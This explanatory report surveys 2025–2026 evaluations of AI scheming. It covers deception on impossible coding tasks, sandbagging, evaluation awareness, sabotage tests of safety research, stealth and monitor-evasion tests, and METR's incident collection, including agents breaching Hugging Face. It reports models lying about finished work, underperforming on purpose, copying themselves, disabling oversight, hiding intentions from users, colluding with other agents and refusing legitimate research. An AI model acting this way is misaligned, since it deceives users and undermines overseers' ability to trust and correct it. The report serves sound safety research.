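The helpful-only version of GPT-5, which lacks the usual training to refuse harmful requests, lied almost every time. The released model's honesty here therefore probably comes from its training and not from failing to notice that it could lie.

The strong wording made GPT-5 about six times as likely to lie. In those runs it typically reasoned that the goal in the system prompt overrode its usual honesty. The prompt had stated that nothing else mattered, so the lying was partly obedience. Obedience is a weaker explanation for the 3% of runs in which it lied under the plain wording. In one of these, GPT-5 invented a backup refrigerator that the task never mentioned and made up a temperature for it. In other runs, Apollo saw the model construct a similar excuse while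 recognising elsewhere in its reasoning that it was being deceptive.

o3 almost never lied in the Log Falsification test, but it was more deceptive than GPT-5 overall. Across 24 scenarios, Apollo measured average deception rates of 5.1% for o3 and 2.5% for GPT-5, the reverse of their ranking on Log Falsification alone.

A test's result can depend as much on the grader's criteria as on the scenario. In the Impossible Coding Task, Apollo gives the model a programming problem with no solution and checks whether the model claims to have solved it. After OpenAI published the GPT-5 system card, Apollo adopted a stricter definition of deception for this task, and GPT-5's deception rate on the task fell from 57% to 2.1%. If the overall average weights all 24 scenarios equally, this change alone roughly halved the average, from nearly 5% to 2.5%.

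### Ability or inclination?

Apollo Research's *More capable models are better at in-context scheming* compares wordings on an older set of tests, from December 2024. One test gives the model a reason to *sandbag*, or deliberately perform below its ability, because a high score would lead its developers to train the ability out of it. Besides the strong and plain versions, this test has a version that gives the model no goal.

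Apollo had expected the strong wording to override a model's own inclinations, so that the tests would measure only whether the model could work out that scheming would help. It no longer thinks the tests isolate that ability. A model that schemes in 70% of runs may just be more willing to scheme than one that schemes in 30%, and no better at it. Any rate above zero still shows that the model can reason its way to a simple scheme. Apollo considers the version without a goal the only clean measure of what a model tends to do.

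The wording also affects comparisons between models. Apollo ran these tests on the early snapshot of Claude Opus 4 that had worried it in May 2025 and on the version Anthropic released. The released model schemed about half as often as the snapshot when given a plain goal or none, but the two did not differ significantly when given a strong goal. Apollo had advised Anthropic not to deploy the snapshot, and is still unsure whether that advice was too cautious. It finds it hard to turn results from such simple scenarios into advice about real use.

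### Training models not to scheme

OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) describes an attempt by OpenAI and Apollo to train scheming out of models. They counted *covert actions*, defined as deliberately withholding or distorting information relevant to the task. Before attempting this training, they found covert actions in models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic.

OpenAI then taught versions of o3 and o4-mini a short list of principles, such as taking no covert actions and reporting any violations, and trained them to reason about these principles before acting. Different researchers built the 26 evaluations used to test the models, with more than 180 scenarios, to check that the models had not just learned to pass the training scenarios. The rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini.

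The training had a smaller effect on a set of conversations that resemble ordinary ChatGPT use and might prompt a model to deceive, for example by claiming to have improved code when it hasn't. Deception in these conversations fell from 31.4% to 14.2%. OpenAI warns that the methods differ too much for a direct comparison, and doesn't fully understand why the reduction was smaller. One possible reason is that the training also made models more likely to recognise a test, which by itself lowers the rate of covert actions.

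A low rate after such training is ambiguous, because a model that has stopped scheming looks the same from outside as one that has learned to hide it better. The researchers tried to distinguish the two by reading the model's chain of thought, which works only if training hasn't taught the model to keep its intentions out of it.

The 13% rate for o3 also differs from the 5.1% reported for o3 in Apollo's GPT-5 report. The two rates are averages over different sets of scenarios, so neither is a general deception rate for o3.

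### Apollo's findings in 2026

Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report*, from April 2026, includes Apollo's results for the model. With plainly worded goals, Muse Spark took covert actions at an average rate of 8%. The highest rate was 30%, on impossible coding tasks. In another test, it lied in 15% of runs because a second AI agent helping with the task asked it to.

Under strong incentives, Muse Spark often copied itself to another server and replaced its planned successor. It also tried to disable oversight, at what Meta calls significant rates, in scenarios where it learned both that the company planned to retrain it and where to find the monitoring settings. Neither result shows that the model would try this without such incentives, or that it could succeed against a real company's security.

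The sandbagging result is more informative about the model's own tendencies. Muse Spark underperformed even when Apollo gave it no goal and only explained how its score would affect its release. Meta reports an underperformance rate of 32%. In Meta's own tests on chemistry and biology questions, similar pressure lowered scores by only two to four percentage points on average, and the drop was statistically significant on two of six question sets. Meta points out that Apollo described the stakes more explicitly. Apollo warned that Muse Spark recognised tests so often that its good behaviour was hard to interpret.

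OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports more reassuring results for GPT-5.6 Sol. When Apollo gave Sol an incentive to answer questions wrongly, Sol's accuracy did not drop. But in another sandbagging test, Sol completely misidentified the test's purpose in about 70% of runs. Its behaviour may reflect that mistake, so this test is weaker evidence about sandbagging.

### What does a rate of 29% estimate?

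OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.5, released in April 2026, reports that the model lied about completing Apollo's impossible programming task in 29% of runs. The rate was 7% for GPT-5.4 and 10% for GPT-5.3-Codex. GPT-5.5 did not deceive in any of Apollo's other tests of covert action.

The 29% estimates how often this version of the model, with this prompt and these tools, will claim success on this one impossible problem. It doesn't estimate how often GPT-5.5 lies about its work, because most coding tasks are possible. If one request in a hundred were impossible and the model lied about 29% of those, a user would get about three such false claims per thousand requests. If one request in ten were impossible, the user would get 29. The test can't show which case is closer to real use, or whether the rate would be the same for other impossible problems.

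More runs would make the estimate more precise, but it would still describe a single task. If Apollo ran the task 100 times, the true rate for that task could plausibly be anywhere from 20% to 38%. With 10,000 runs, the range would narrow to between 28% and 30%.

Averaging has the opposite problem, because it can hide a high rate on a single test. A model that lies in 29% of runs on one test and never on nine others has an average rate of 2.9% across the ten tests.

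The comparison with earlier models is more useful because Apollo gave all three models the same task. The rise from 7% to 29% suggests that GPT-5.5 is more inclined to make this false claim. 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* (2026) links the figure to METR's finding that agents often cheat on very hard tasks. When METR made one programming task hard enough, Claude Opus 4.6 tried to cheat in about 80% of attempts. Agents working at the limit of their abilities are therefore likely to make more false claims than an average rate implies.

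A model could learn to falsely claim success without having a hidden goal, simply because its training rewarded work that looked finished. Despite the 29% result, Apollo did not find that GPT-5.5 posed a substantially higher risk of catastrophic scheming than earlier models.

### Would models sabotage safety research?

In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), Souly, Kirk and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute tested whether a model working as a research assistant inside an AI company would deliberately do safety research badly. They tested Claude Opus 4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, a pre-release snapshot of Claude Opus 4.5, and GPT-5.

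Souly and colleagues used Petri, an open-source tool in which one language model simulates the surroundings of another. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the user's messages and made up the results of the commands that the tested model ran. If the tested model refused or suspected a test, Sonnet could return to an earlier point and try a different approach. The researchers imitated Claude Code's tools and instructions to make the scenarios more realistic.

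Each scenario combines four choices:

| Choice | Examples |
|---|---|
| Purpose of the research | Reducing a model's drive to preserve itself, or improving its mathematics |
| Method | Writing training data, or choosing a monitor |
| Model that the research would change or monitor | The tested model itself, or another model |
| Way of working | Alone, or with a user |

This design lets the researchers change one element at a time and see whether the behaviour changes with it.

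An automatic grader flagged a small share of runs as sabotage. People read a subset of the flagged runs, and every one they read was a false alarm. In most of these, the model had given a reasonable justification for a choice that wasn't the best one. The researchers found no confirmed cases of sabotage by any of the four models.

An agent that commits no sabotage in a test may still do so at a low rate. After 300 independent runs without sabotage, for example, the true rate could be as high as 1%, at 95% confidence. At that rate, an agent that did 1,000 research tasks a day would sabotage about ten of them.

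The Opus 4.5 snapshot and Sonnet 4.5 often refused to do the research, objecting, for instance, to making models less likely to report wrongdoing or to helping train themselves. Refusals depended mainly on the purpose of the research, and overall it made no difference whether the research would change the tested model or another one. Sonnet 4.5 even refused a real request from a team member who wanted help formatting descriptions of these scenarios. Open refusal is much less dangerous than sabotage, because the people in charge know about it. But it also leaves less evidence about whether a model would sabotage the research, since a model can't sabotage a task it has declined.

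Souly and colleagues acknowledge that a model might sabotage research only when it is confident of not getting caught, or in response to some trigger they didn't try. They tested a limited set of scenarios and didn't test other kinds of sabotage, such as corrupting training data. When asked, the Claude models could distinguish the sabotage scenarios from real coding work. The result is weakest for GPT-5, because the researchers couldn't read its full chain of thought and so were less likely to spot hidden intentions.

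AISI later tested GPT-5.6 Sol and again found no confirmed sabotage, this time without any refusals. It also ran a version of the test that starts midway, after sabotage or reasoning about sabotage has already occurred. OpenAI reports that Sol actively continued the sabotage in about 1% of these runs, compared with 1% for GPT-5.5 and 2% for GPT-5.4. In 76% of the cases where Sol continued, it discussed the sabotage in its chain of thought but did not tell the user. The 1% applies only once sabotage is under way, so it does not measure how often Sol would sabotage research tasks in general.

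### Could a model get away with it?

Google DeepMind has developed tests for a different safety argument: a model that is bad enough at scheming can't do serious harm that way. In *Evaluating Frontier Models for Stealth and Situational Awareness*, Phuong, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026) present five tests of stealth, the ability to get around oversight, and eleven of situational awareness, the ability to reason about oneself and one's surroundings. They argue a model that fails these tests is almost certainly incapable of causing severe harm through scheming in real use. None of the models they originally tested showed concerning levels of either ability.

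The stealth tests give the model a task to carry out secretly, so success is weak evidence of what it would do unprompted. In one, an email assistant has to work out which emails a monitor reads and then leak confidential information. In the situational awareness tests, an agent on a simulated computer runs into an unexplained restriction, such as a disabled tool, and has to find the cause and get around it.

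Meta ran four of the stealth tests and all eleven situational awareness tests on four models from 2026. A model passes a situational awareness test if it succeeds in more than 20% of runs.

| Model | Average success in stealth tests | Situational awareness tests passed |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 61% | 6 of 11 |
| Muse Spark | 40% | 4 of 11 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 18% | 6 of 11 |
| GPT-5.4 | 14% | 6 of 11 |

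The argument from inability depends on the model failing, so it is hard to apply to Gemini 3.1 Pro, which succeeded in most of its stealth runs. Claude Opus 4.6 scored only 18% on stealth, but Meta found that it often refused the hidden task, so the score partly reflects unwillingness. To show that such a model couldn't succeed, an evaluator would need to test a version that attempts the task, such as a helpful-only model.

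A model that scores high on these tests might still fail to scheme successfully in real use, where it might face better monitoring. In SHADE-Arena, another set of tests with hidden tasks, Muse Spark completed both its assigned job and the hidden one in 36% of runs without a monitor. Its success rate was 9% with a monitor that read its actions and replies, and below 2% when the monitor could also read its chain of thought.

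### The comparison with talking apes

Some of the strongest criticism of staged tests has come from AISI itself. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) compares research on scheming with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language. A chimpanzee called Washoe learned 132 signs and, on first seeing a swan, signed "water bird". Researchers collected such stories but seldom checked whether chance or their own behaviour could explain them.

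The psychologist Herbert Terrace recorded every exchange between his chimpanzee, Nim, and its trainers. He found that the trainers had been unconsciously prompting Nim to make the right signs. Nim's longest "sentence", 16 signs long, was a jumble of repeated requests for an orange. His behaviour fitted a simpler explanation, that he made signs until he got what he wanted. Funding for ape language research collapsed after Terrace published his results.

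Summerfield and colleagues see similar weaknesses in research on scheming. They think it relies too much on striking anecdotes, lacks proper control conditions, doesn't specify what would count as scheming, and describes models in mental terms without justification. In one test they cite, the prompt tells the model to achieve its goal at all costs. If the model then disables an oversight mechanism, the people running the test may have prompted the behaviour, as Nim's trainers did.

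The two wordings in Log Falsification are the kind of control the critics want. GPT-5 lied far less often with the plain goal, which partly supports their view, but it still lied sometimes.

Anecdotes can show that a behaviour is possible, but not how common it is. In one run, the early snapshot of Claude Opus 4 forged a legal document and wrote a script meant to keep restoring its preferred settings. Apollo Research calls this its most extreme example and says the plan would probably have failed even in the test. Apollo saw weaker versions in several other runs. The newer studies by Apollo and AISI rely mainly on rates across many scenarios.

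Many scenarios are contrived. The Agentic Misalignment benchmark lets a model protect itself or its goal by means such as blackmail, and deliberately offers no ethical way to do so. When Meta ran it, Muse Spark and Gemini 3.1 Pro took harmful actions in about half of the runs, while GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 took none. All four models faced the same scenario, so the scenario can't fully explain the harmful actions. But the rates don't predict behaviour in ordinary work, where an agent usually has an honest option. Anthropic has revised Petri to make its simulated scenarios look less like tests, but METR still gives staged tests little weight.

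The objection to mental language is harder to answer. Even "covert action", which sounds like a neutral description of behaviour, is defined as deliberate withholding or distortion, so a grader still has to judge intent. For some purposes intent doesn't matter, because a false temperature misleads the auditor either way. It matters more for predicting what the model will do next. If GPT-5.5 claims success because its training rewarded work that looked finished, the false claims should appear mainly where nobody checks the work properly, and better checks during training might remove them. If a model lies to protect a goal of its own, it might pass those checks and deceive people about something else.

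Summerfield and colleagues accept that AI systems could in theory learn to scheme, partly because the text they learn from is full of human scheming. They want stricter methods because the consequences could be serious.

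## Does a model behave differently when it knows it is being tested?

Some models do, but the size of the change varies widely and developers seldom publish it. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access to Maintain State of the Art* (2026) gives one of the clearest examples, from joint work with OpenAI. When the researchers removed thoughts about being tested from the reasoning of OpenAI's o3, its rate of covert actions rose from 13.2% to 24.2%.

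Most published figures on *evaluation awareness* measure whether a model can recognise a test or whether it says it may be in one, not whether it behaves differently as a result. A model may be able to tell a test from real work and never mention it. It may also say that it could be in a test and then do what it would have done anyway. A test result misleads only if the behaviour changes, so a reader has to check which of these a figure measures.

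### Can models tell a test from real work?

The simplest way to find out is to ask the models. Souly and colleagues did so in the UK AI Security Institute's study of sabotage in safety research. For examples of real work, they used records of the institute's staff working with Claude Code. A language model summarised the tasks in those records, and the researchers ran the same tasks in their simulated environment. This let them compare real and simulated versions of ordinary work with each other and with their sabotage scenarios.

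In one method, a model reads two transcripts and picks the one more likely to come from an evaluation, so guessing would be right half the time. In the other, the researchers put one transcript in the model's context, as if the model had just finished the task, and ask whether the task was an evaluation.

With ordinary tasks, most models did worse than guessing when they compared pairs. The best, the pre-release snapshot of Claude Opus 4.5, was right 62% of the time. Models recognised the sabotage scenarios much more easily, and often explained that the stakes were higher and the subject matter more sensitive than in the real coding work.

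Souly and colleagues conclude that the remaining clues come mainly from the task rather than the environment. Evaluators can fix a bad environment, such as one where a tool returns obviously fake output. When Sonnet 4.5 compared the institute's version of Petri with the original, it judged the institute's version less like a test 74% of the time. Clues in the task are harder to remove, because companies probably don't yet give models such high-stakes work.

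A model that suspects a task is a test would presumably also be suspicious if it got the same task in real use, so the test would still represent its behaviour. Souly and colleagues make this argument for cases where tests and real use contain the same mix of tasks. The argument would fail if the model could find out during real use that the situation was real, for instance by seeing its commands take effect on outside systems.

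### How often do models mention it?

Asking a model whether it is being tested prompts it to look for clues, so its answer doesn't show whether it would have wondered without being asked. To measure that, Souly and colleagues had a language model search the transcripts for any mention of being tested, and people checked those it flagged.

| Model | Mentions a possible test, without reasoning first | With reasoning |
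|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 (snapshot) | 12.7% | 17.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 26.5% | 36.3% |

GPT-5 never mentioned a test, but the researchers couldn't read its reasoning, so its zero is weak evidence that it had no suspicions.

These rates include passing remarks. Models often raised the possibility of a test, carried on with the task and later reasoned confidently as if the situation were real. The rates also depend on how researchers count. Petri can return to an earlier point in a scenario when the tested model voices suspicion, so one scenario can have several branches. Counting only the last branch generally gives a lower rate, because it leaves out abandoned branches in which the model was suspicious.

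### Why GPT-5.6 Sol's rate seems to go both down and up

Apollo Research found statements that the model was in an alignment evaluation in 16% of samples from GPT-5.6 Sol, compared with 43% from a checkpoint of GPT-5.5. But in some secondary reports, Sol has the higher rate of reasoning about evaluation, at 55.4% compared with 41.2%.

Both comparisons come from OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6, which includes Apollo's result and OpenAI's own measurement of *metagaming*. OpenAI defines metagaming as reasoning about how the model will be graded, rewarded or monitored, rather than only about the situation in the prompt. The card's text doesn't give the 55.4% or the 41.2%. It describes Sol's rate as "slightly higher" than GPT-5.5's at the same reasoning effort, and shows the rates only in charts. OpenAI revised some of those charts on 27 June, so figures read from them may depend on the version.

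A model can do a lot of metagaming without ever saying that it is in an alignment test. For example, a model fixing a bug might reason that hidden tests will probably check what happens with an empty file. This is reasoning about grading, so it would count as metagaming, but Apollo would not count it. Apollo and OpenAI also used different sets of tests. The two findings can therefore both be correct, and Mowshowitz, in *GPT-5.6*, reads them as showing that Sol often talks about being graded but seldom about being in an evaluation.

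Some metagaming is harmless. If a test measures whether a model can write in capital letters, thinking about how a program will check its code may not affect the result. The same thoughts are a bigger problem in a test of programming ability. OpenAI therefore uses a monitoring model to rate, from 0 to 100, how badly the reasoning undermines each test. The monitor bases this rating on the chain of thought alone, so it is judging the reasoning's effect on the test rather than measuring it.

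Sol's lower rate in Apollo's tests could mean that it is less aware of being tested, or that it is equally aware and mentions it less. The UK institute's figures for Sol are ambiguous for the same reason. They were lower still, at 3.2% in its main sabotage test and 9% in the version that starts after sabotage has begun.

Changes during training give some reason to suspect that models can remain aware of being tested but stop saying so. OpenAI found that o3 and newer models reasoned more about grading and oversight as capability training went on, in games as well as in tests. During Sol's training, verbalized metagaming fell considerably on some sets of evaluations but rose slightly across the training tasks. Mowshowitz presumes that it fell because Sol stopped putting its awareness into words. OpenAI says it published the changes because of this possibility, but it hasn't shown that this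 happened.

### Does the behaviour change?

An evaluator learns more by keeping the scenario the same and changing whether the model believes it is being tested. Comparing the runs in which a model mentions a test with those in which it doesn't can mislead, because a crude scenario might be easy to recognize as a test and also give the model little reason to misbehave. The model would then behave better in the runs where it mentions a test, for reasons unrelated to its suspicion.

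Apollo and OpenAI did this with o3 by editing its reasoning. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) did it with two Anthropic models by adding a line to the prompt saying that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour. The environment was a *honeypot*, a test that deliberately leaves an opportunity to cheat.

| Model | Change | Misbehaviour before | Misbehaviour after |
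|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | Thoughts about being tested removed | 13.2% | 24.2% |
| o3 | Thoughts about being tested inserted | 24.5% | 18.6% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Told that it is in a benchmark | 57% | 53% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Told that it is in a benchmark | 34% | 7% |

The two o3 experiments support each other, because removing thoughts about being tested made o3 behave worse and inserting them made it behave better. Editing the thoughts might have had side effects, such as removing some of the model's general caution along with its suspicion. Even with the inserted thoughts, o3 took covert actions in 18.6% of runs, so awareness reduced the misbehaviour without stopping it.

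When an added line told the models that they were in a benchmark, Fable 5.1 cheated about as often as it did without the line, while Fable 5.2 cheated a fifth as often. The line may have worked partly as an instruction, since a model could take it as a hint not to cheat. The comparison also doesn't show how often Fable 5.2 would recognise a test without being told. peralice calls the work very tentative. It took a couple of days, the chart covers one environment, and peralice chose the wording that had revealed the most in earlier experiments.

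Other results from the same post suggest that Fable 5.2 can recognise honeypots unaided. It cheated in about 10% of runs on a benchmark of honeypots, a third of Claude Opus 5.5's rate. But it did cheat on a programming task whose scoring was accidentally flawed. peralice's impression is that Fable 5.2 lies and exploits weak scoring about as often as Opus 5.5, and differs mainly in how it treats obvious tests. If that is right, its low rate of cheating on the benchmark is weak evidence of how it would behave when it finds an unplanned flaw.

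### How a low test rate can hide a higher real one

Suppose a model misbehaves in 1% of runs when it suspects a test and in 10% when it doesn't. It suspects a test in 80% of the evaluator's runs, but in only 5% of runs in real work.

| Setting | Contribution of suspicious runs | Contribution of other runs | Overall misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation | 80% × 1% = 0.8% | 20% × 10% = 2% | 2.8% |
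| Real use | 5% × 1% = 0.05% | 95% × 10% = 9.5% | about 9.6% |

The evaluator would report 2.8%, less than a third of the real rate.

Leaving out the runs in which the model mentions a test would only partly correct the measured rate. Suppose the model mentions its suspicion in only half of the runs where it suspects a test. The evaluator discards 40% of the runs and keeps 60%, but in two thirds of the runs kept, the model suspected a test without saying so. The misbehaviour rate in the remaining runs is 4%, still less than half the real rate.

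The gap would be smaller for a model that reacted as mildly as o3 did when researchers removed its thoughts about testing. With 13.2% and 24.2% in place of 1% and 10%, the evaluator would find a rate of about 15%, and the real rate would be about 24%. A reader therefore can't work out from an awareness rate alone how far to adjust a test result.

Tests can also overstate how often a model misbehaves. OpenAI points out that a model may be careless if it concludes that it is in a toy environment where nothing real is at stake.

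### Looking inside the model

When a model doesn't state its suspicion that it is being tested, evaluators can look for signs of it in the model's *activations*, the many numbers it computes at each step as it processes text. Researchers can record these while the model reads some prompts that describe a test and others that describe real use, then look for a pattern that separates the two. A *probe* then checks for this pattern in new runs.

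According to Apollo Research, Anthropic studied Claude Mythos Preview using probes and a tool that translates activations into words, and found unspoken awareness of being tested at a rate of 6.5%, about eight times the 0.8% rate at which the model mentioned it. In separate work with another translation method, Anthropic found signs of awareness in 16% of cases where the model never mentioned being tested. The translations can be wrong, and a pattern that represents tests in general could also appear when a model is only thinking about software tests.

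Researchers can also suppress a pattern while the model runs, which comes closer to making the model treat a test as real. When Anthropic did this with Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview, some forms of misaligned behaviour increased, the same direction as the o3 result. Apollo's summary doesn't include the size of the increase, so readers can't use the summary to correct the misbehaviour rates that Anthropic published for these models.

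Suppressing a pattern may affect more than the model's belief that it is being tested. If the same pattern also helps the model detect suspicious requests, weakening it could make the model behave worse in real situations too. As a control, researchers can suppress an unrelated pattern equally strongly and check whether behaviour changes as much.

Anthropic's more recent figures are higher but harder to interpret. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) examines the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2. An automated investigator read the model's internal signals in each transcript from a simulated audit, and a second model scored the evidence of awareness from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means the signals connect the awareness to a concrete choice or action. Mythos 5.2 scored at least 6 in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos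 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

This 43% is unrelated to Apollo's 43% for GPT-5.5, which counts only what the model said. Taken literally, Anthropic's figure means that awareness of a test influenced a choice in 43% of audits. cheema objects that the wording leaves this unclear, and that Anthropic says little or nothing about whether the awareness made behaviour better or worse, or by how much. The test may still be sound if the model chose to point out that the situation looked artificial, but the result is misleading if the model decided against sabotage because someone might be watching.

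Anthropic's published constitution for Claude allows the model to recognise tests but asks it to behave the same way regardless. cheema calls this *evaluation invariance*. This may be a more realistic goal than designing tests that no model can recognise, since more capable models will probably detect more clues. To show that a model meets this goal, a developer would have to publish its misbehaviour rates with and without awareness that it is being tested.

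### Sandbagging

A model that recognises a test might also sandbag, or deliberately underperform. Its capability scores would then be too low, which is dangerous when a developer relies on them to argue that the model can't do serious harm.

The effect on a time horizon could be large. Suppose a model deliberately fails one in five of the long tasks it could solve. Its measured success rate would then be 50% on tasks where its true rate is 62.5%. With the slope calculated earlier for Claude Opus 4.5, the measured horizon would be a little under half the true one. The extra failures would look like ordinary ones, and the bootstrap interval would not account for them.

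Apollo's and Meta's sandbagging tests give a model a reason to fail, so they work only if the model takes that incentive seriously. Mowshowitz points out that a model that recognises such an obvious test can pass by answering correctly. He is also suspicious of how often Sol was wrong about what a test was for. A model that optimises for the wrong grader can score badly without appearing to sabotage anything.

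When METR evaluated GPT-5 in August 2025, it instead read a portion of the model's reasoning for signs of sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance. In several runs GPT-5 correctly concluded that it was being tested, and in one it identified METR as the tester. METR found no clear evidence of sandbagging. But this review, like the one after the anti-scheming training, would miss any intentions that training had taught the model to leave out of its reasoning.

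Outsiders can't see how a developer trained its model, so METR combined its review with a checklist of assurances from OpenAI about GPT-5 and its training. METR learned things from the checklist that it could not have learned by testing, but it had to take OpenAI's answers on trust. METR acknowledged that its case would not hold against a model that strategically sabotaged the evaluation with METR's methods in mind.

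### How much could a model keep out of its reasoning?

OpenAI tests whether a model can control its chain of thought by telling it to do so, for example by avoiding certain words that the problem calls for. When the reasoning was about 5,000 tokens long, Sol succeeded only 1.3% of the time, compared with 0.4% for GPT-5.5 and 0.7% for GPT-5.4. Mowshowitz notes that the test assumes full cooperation, and expects models to show more control when it matters. A model could also hide its ability by deliberately doing badly on the test.

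A model could also reason without writing anything down. The UK institute estimated that Sol can solve mathematics problems this way that would take a person up to 3.6 minutes, compared with 2.3 minutes for GPT-5.5. It concluded that Sol can't yet reliably develop and maintain a subtle hidden strategy without monitors noticing.

Sol seems to consider who is watching. When the institute asked it for impossibly good results on machine-learning tasks, Sol anticipated how someone might check its work, and in some cases took more sophisticated steps than GPT-5.5 to avoid those checks. It called its strategies cheating in its reasoning, but often played them down or left them out in its reports to the user. So for now, an evaluator who can read Sol's full reasoning has a considerable advantage over one who sees only its actions and messages.

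### The case for deeper access

In its evaluation of Sol, METR (2026) was somewhat reassured by how openly the model cheated, because this suggested that OpenAI would also notice more dangerous tendencies. But METR might become more worried if future models showed far fewer faults, since those models could have learned to evade detection. In some of the incidents that OpenAI reported to METR, the model had already tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misalignment.

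By this reasoning, seeing some faults in tests is partly reassuring, because a model that shows none may be hiding them. Good behaviour in tests therefore can't settle whether a model is better or just more evasive. METR thinks telling the two apart requires deep access to the developer's internal systems, which traditional pre-release testing doesn't provide.

Apollo Research asks that outside evaluators get at least the model's raw chain of thought and activations, versions with fewer safeguards, and the ability to train the model further. It also asks that they be able to suppress the model's awareness of testing if the developer does so in its own evaluations. For example, Apollo could not have run the o3 experiment without permission to edit the model's reasoning.

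Apollo, as an evaluator, would benefit from access to models' internals, and one part of its argument goes further than the evidence. It wants evaluators to assume that awareness of being tested is always present and materially affects every result obtained without that access. Fable 5.1 hardly changed its behaviour when told about the test, and most models in the UK study couldn't tell simulated coding work from real work. The assumption is a sensible precaution when a test is meant to show that a model is safe, but it isn't true of all models.

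Another approach is to build tests from real use. In *deployment simulation*, OpenAI takes past conversations with an older model and has the new model write the final reply. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* reports that models suspect a test about as rarely in these simulations as in actual use, and much less often than in traditional evaluations. OpenAI likewise found very little metagaming when it tested Sol this way.

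The method is harder to apply to agents, because another model has to simulate the results of their commands. OpenAI showed Sol pairs of records, one from a real coding session and one from a simulated session, and asked it to pick the real one. Sol chose the simulated one 42% of the time, close to the 50% expected if it couldn't tell them apart. But replayed sessions contain only the kinds of situation that users have already created. They rarely include opportunities to sabotage safety research or escape oversight, the situations in which models most easily recognise a staged test.

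## What do incidents in real use add?

METR uses "incident" to mean a case in which an agent deliberately acted against its user's intentions in a situation that nobody had designed to bring this out. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR assessed whether agents inside four AI companies might attempt something harmful. It gave little weight to staged tests and more to incidents.

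METR's progress report mentions this choice without explaining it, but incidents avoid two weaknesses of staged tests: contrived prompts and models' awareness of being tested. In an incident, nobody designed the task to tempt the agent, and the misbehaviour has already happened in real use, whether or not the agent suspected a test. But researchers can't control the conditions, and an incident usually happens only once.

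### The 44 incidents

METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* (2026) collects 44 cases.

| Source | Incidents |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's system cards | 21 |
| METR's own capability tests | 18 |
| An OpenAI blog post | 3 |
| Companies in the assessment, anonymously | 2 |

METR believes that most of the 24 public cases happened in real use. The 18 cases from its own tests did not, but METR designed those tests to measure ability, not to provoke misbehaviour. It chose those 18 from more than 100 solutions that involved cheating, keeping the ones that seemed most interesting after a quick review.

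METR scores each case on two scales. *Overreach* is how far the agent knowingly went beyond what the user intended, for example by breaking out of its sandbox or using resources it wasn't supposed to have. *Deception* covers the steps it took to avoid detection or hide what it had done. Each scale has four tiers, based on how much oversight it would have taken to catch or stop the agent. In the top tier, the agent would resist people actively investigating it or trying to shut it down. Claude Opus 4.7 then scored the cases within each tier, including seven from its own system card.

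80,000 Hours describes a case of overreach. Claude Opus 4.6 had instructions to use an older model, GPT-3.5, through an account that had no credit left. It reasoned that the scorer checked only the output, searched online for someone offering a free model, and used that model instead. secureainow describes two cases of deception. One agent faked a screenshot of a web app and presented it as proof that the work was done. Another accidentally saw the correct answer to a problem and widened its confidence interval so that its answer wouldn't look suspiciously precise.

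Of the 44 cases, 25 involve both overreach and deception. In five, the agent took steps that could have fooled the user even on closer review. No agent effectively disabled monitors or erased evidence from its transcript or other logs, so METR concludes that routine monitoring could have caught every case. But the way METR collected the cases partly guarantees this result, because METR would probably have had no case to collect if an agent had successfully erased the evidence.

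### The pattern METR found

When agents faced hard tasks, they routinely deceived people or overstepped limits to finish, or to appear to have finished. METR knew of no agent that had taken egregious action outside artificial scenarios to gain long-term power. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos Preview system card* similarly reports that the model's rare failures generally involved reckless measures to complete a user's difficult task.

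This pattern doesn't rule out a rogue deployment. 80,000 Hours points out that agents usually have to finish a task before their computing budget runs out, and considers this limit the main reason a model in mid-2026 might start a rogue deployment. An agent could take extra computing power just to complete its task, without any longer-term plan.

### The attack on Hugging Face

The largest incident came after the first *Frontier Risk Report*. In July 2026, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent must retrieve a flag by exploiting a known vulnerability in a program. About 30% to 40% of the programs can't be exploited in the required way, though the benchmark's developers did not intend this. About 95% of the agents involved in the attack were copies of an unreleased research model, and the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol.

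According to METR's investigation, an agent with an impossible task noticed on 8 July that other agents were using the same internal system, and left a message there asking for help. Others replied, and within hours the agents had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task.

The agents could have submitted these flags and passed. But they had read the paper describing ExploitGym, and believed that the scorer would also check their transcripts and reject any flag obtained in the wrong way. OpenAI had not set up such a check, but over the next few days hundreds of agents worked on ways to fool the one they expected.

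On 10 July an agent found working Hugging Face credentials exposed on the internet. The agents were looking for records of other ExploitGym runs stored at the company, which might show how the scorer worked. Early the next morning the same agent extracted data from a Hugging Face server, and hundreds of agents dropped other projects to join in. By the afternoon they were running their own code on the company's systems, and later they reached private databases and code. Many of the agents, including the main coordinators, stopped at the same moment early on 12 July, probably because an outside process ended their runs. Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on 13 July.

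The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* (2026) reports that OpenAI took at least a week after the first problematic behaviour to realise that its own models were responsible. By then, Hugging Face had contacted the FBI.

### What the agents' reasoning showed

Early reports, including The Decoder's, said the agents were trying to steal solutions to the test. METR found that this was only part of their goal. An analysis of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour found that about 60 were mainly seeking information about the scorer, and about 30 were mainly seeking solutions or records of other agents' attempts.

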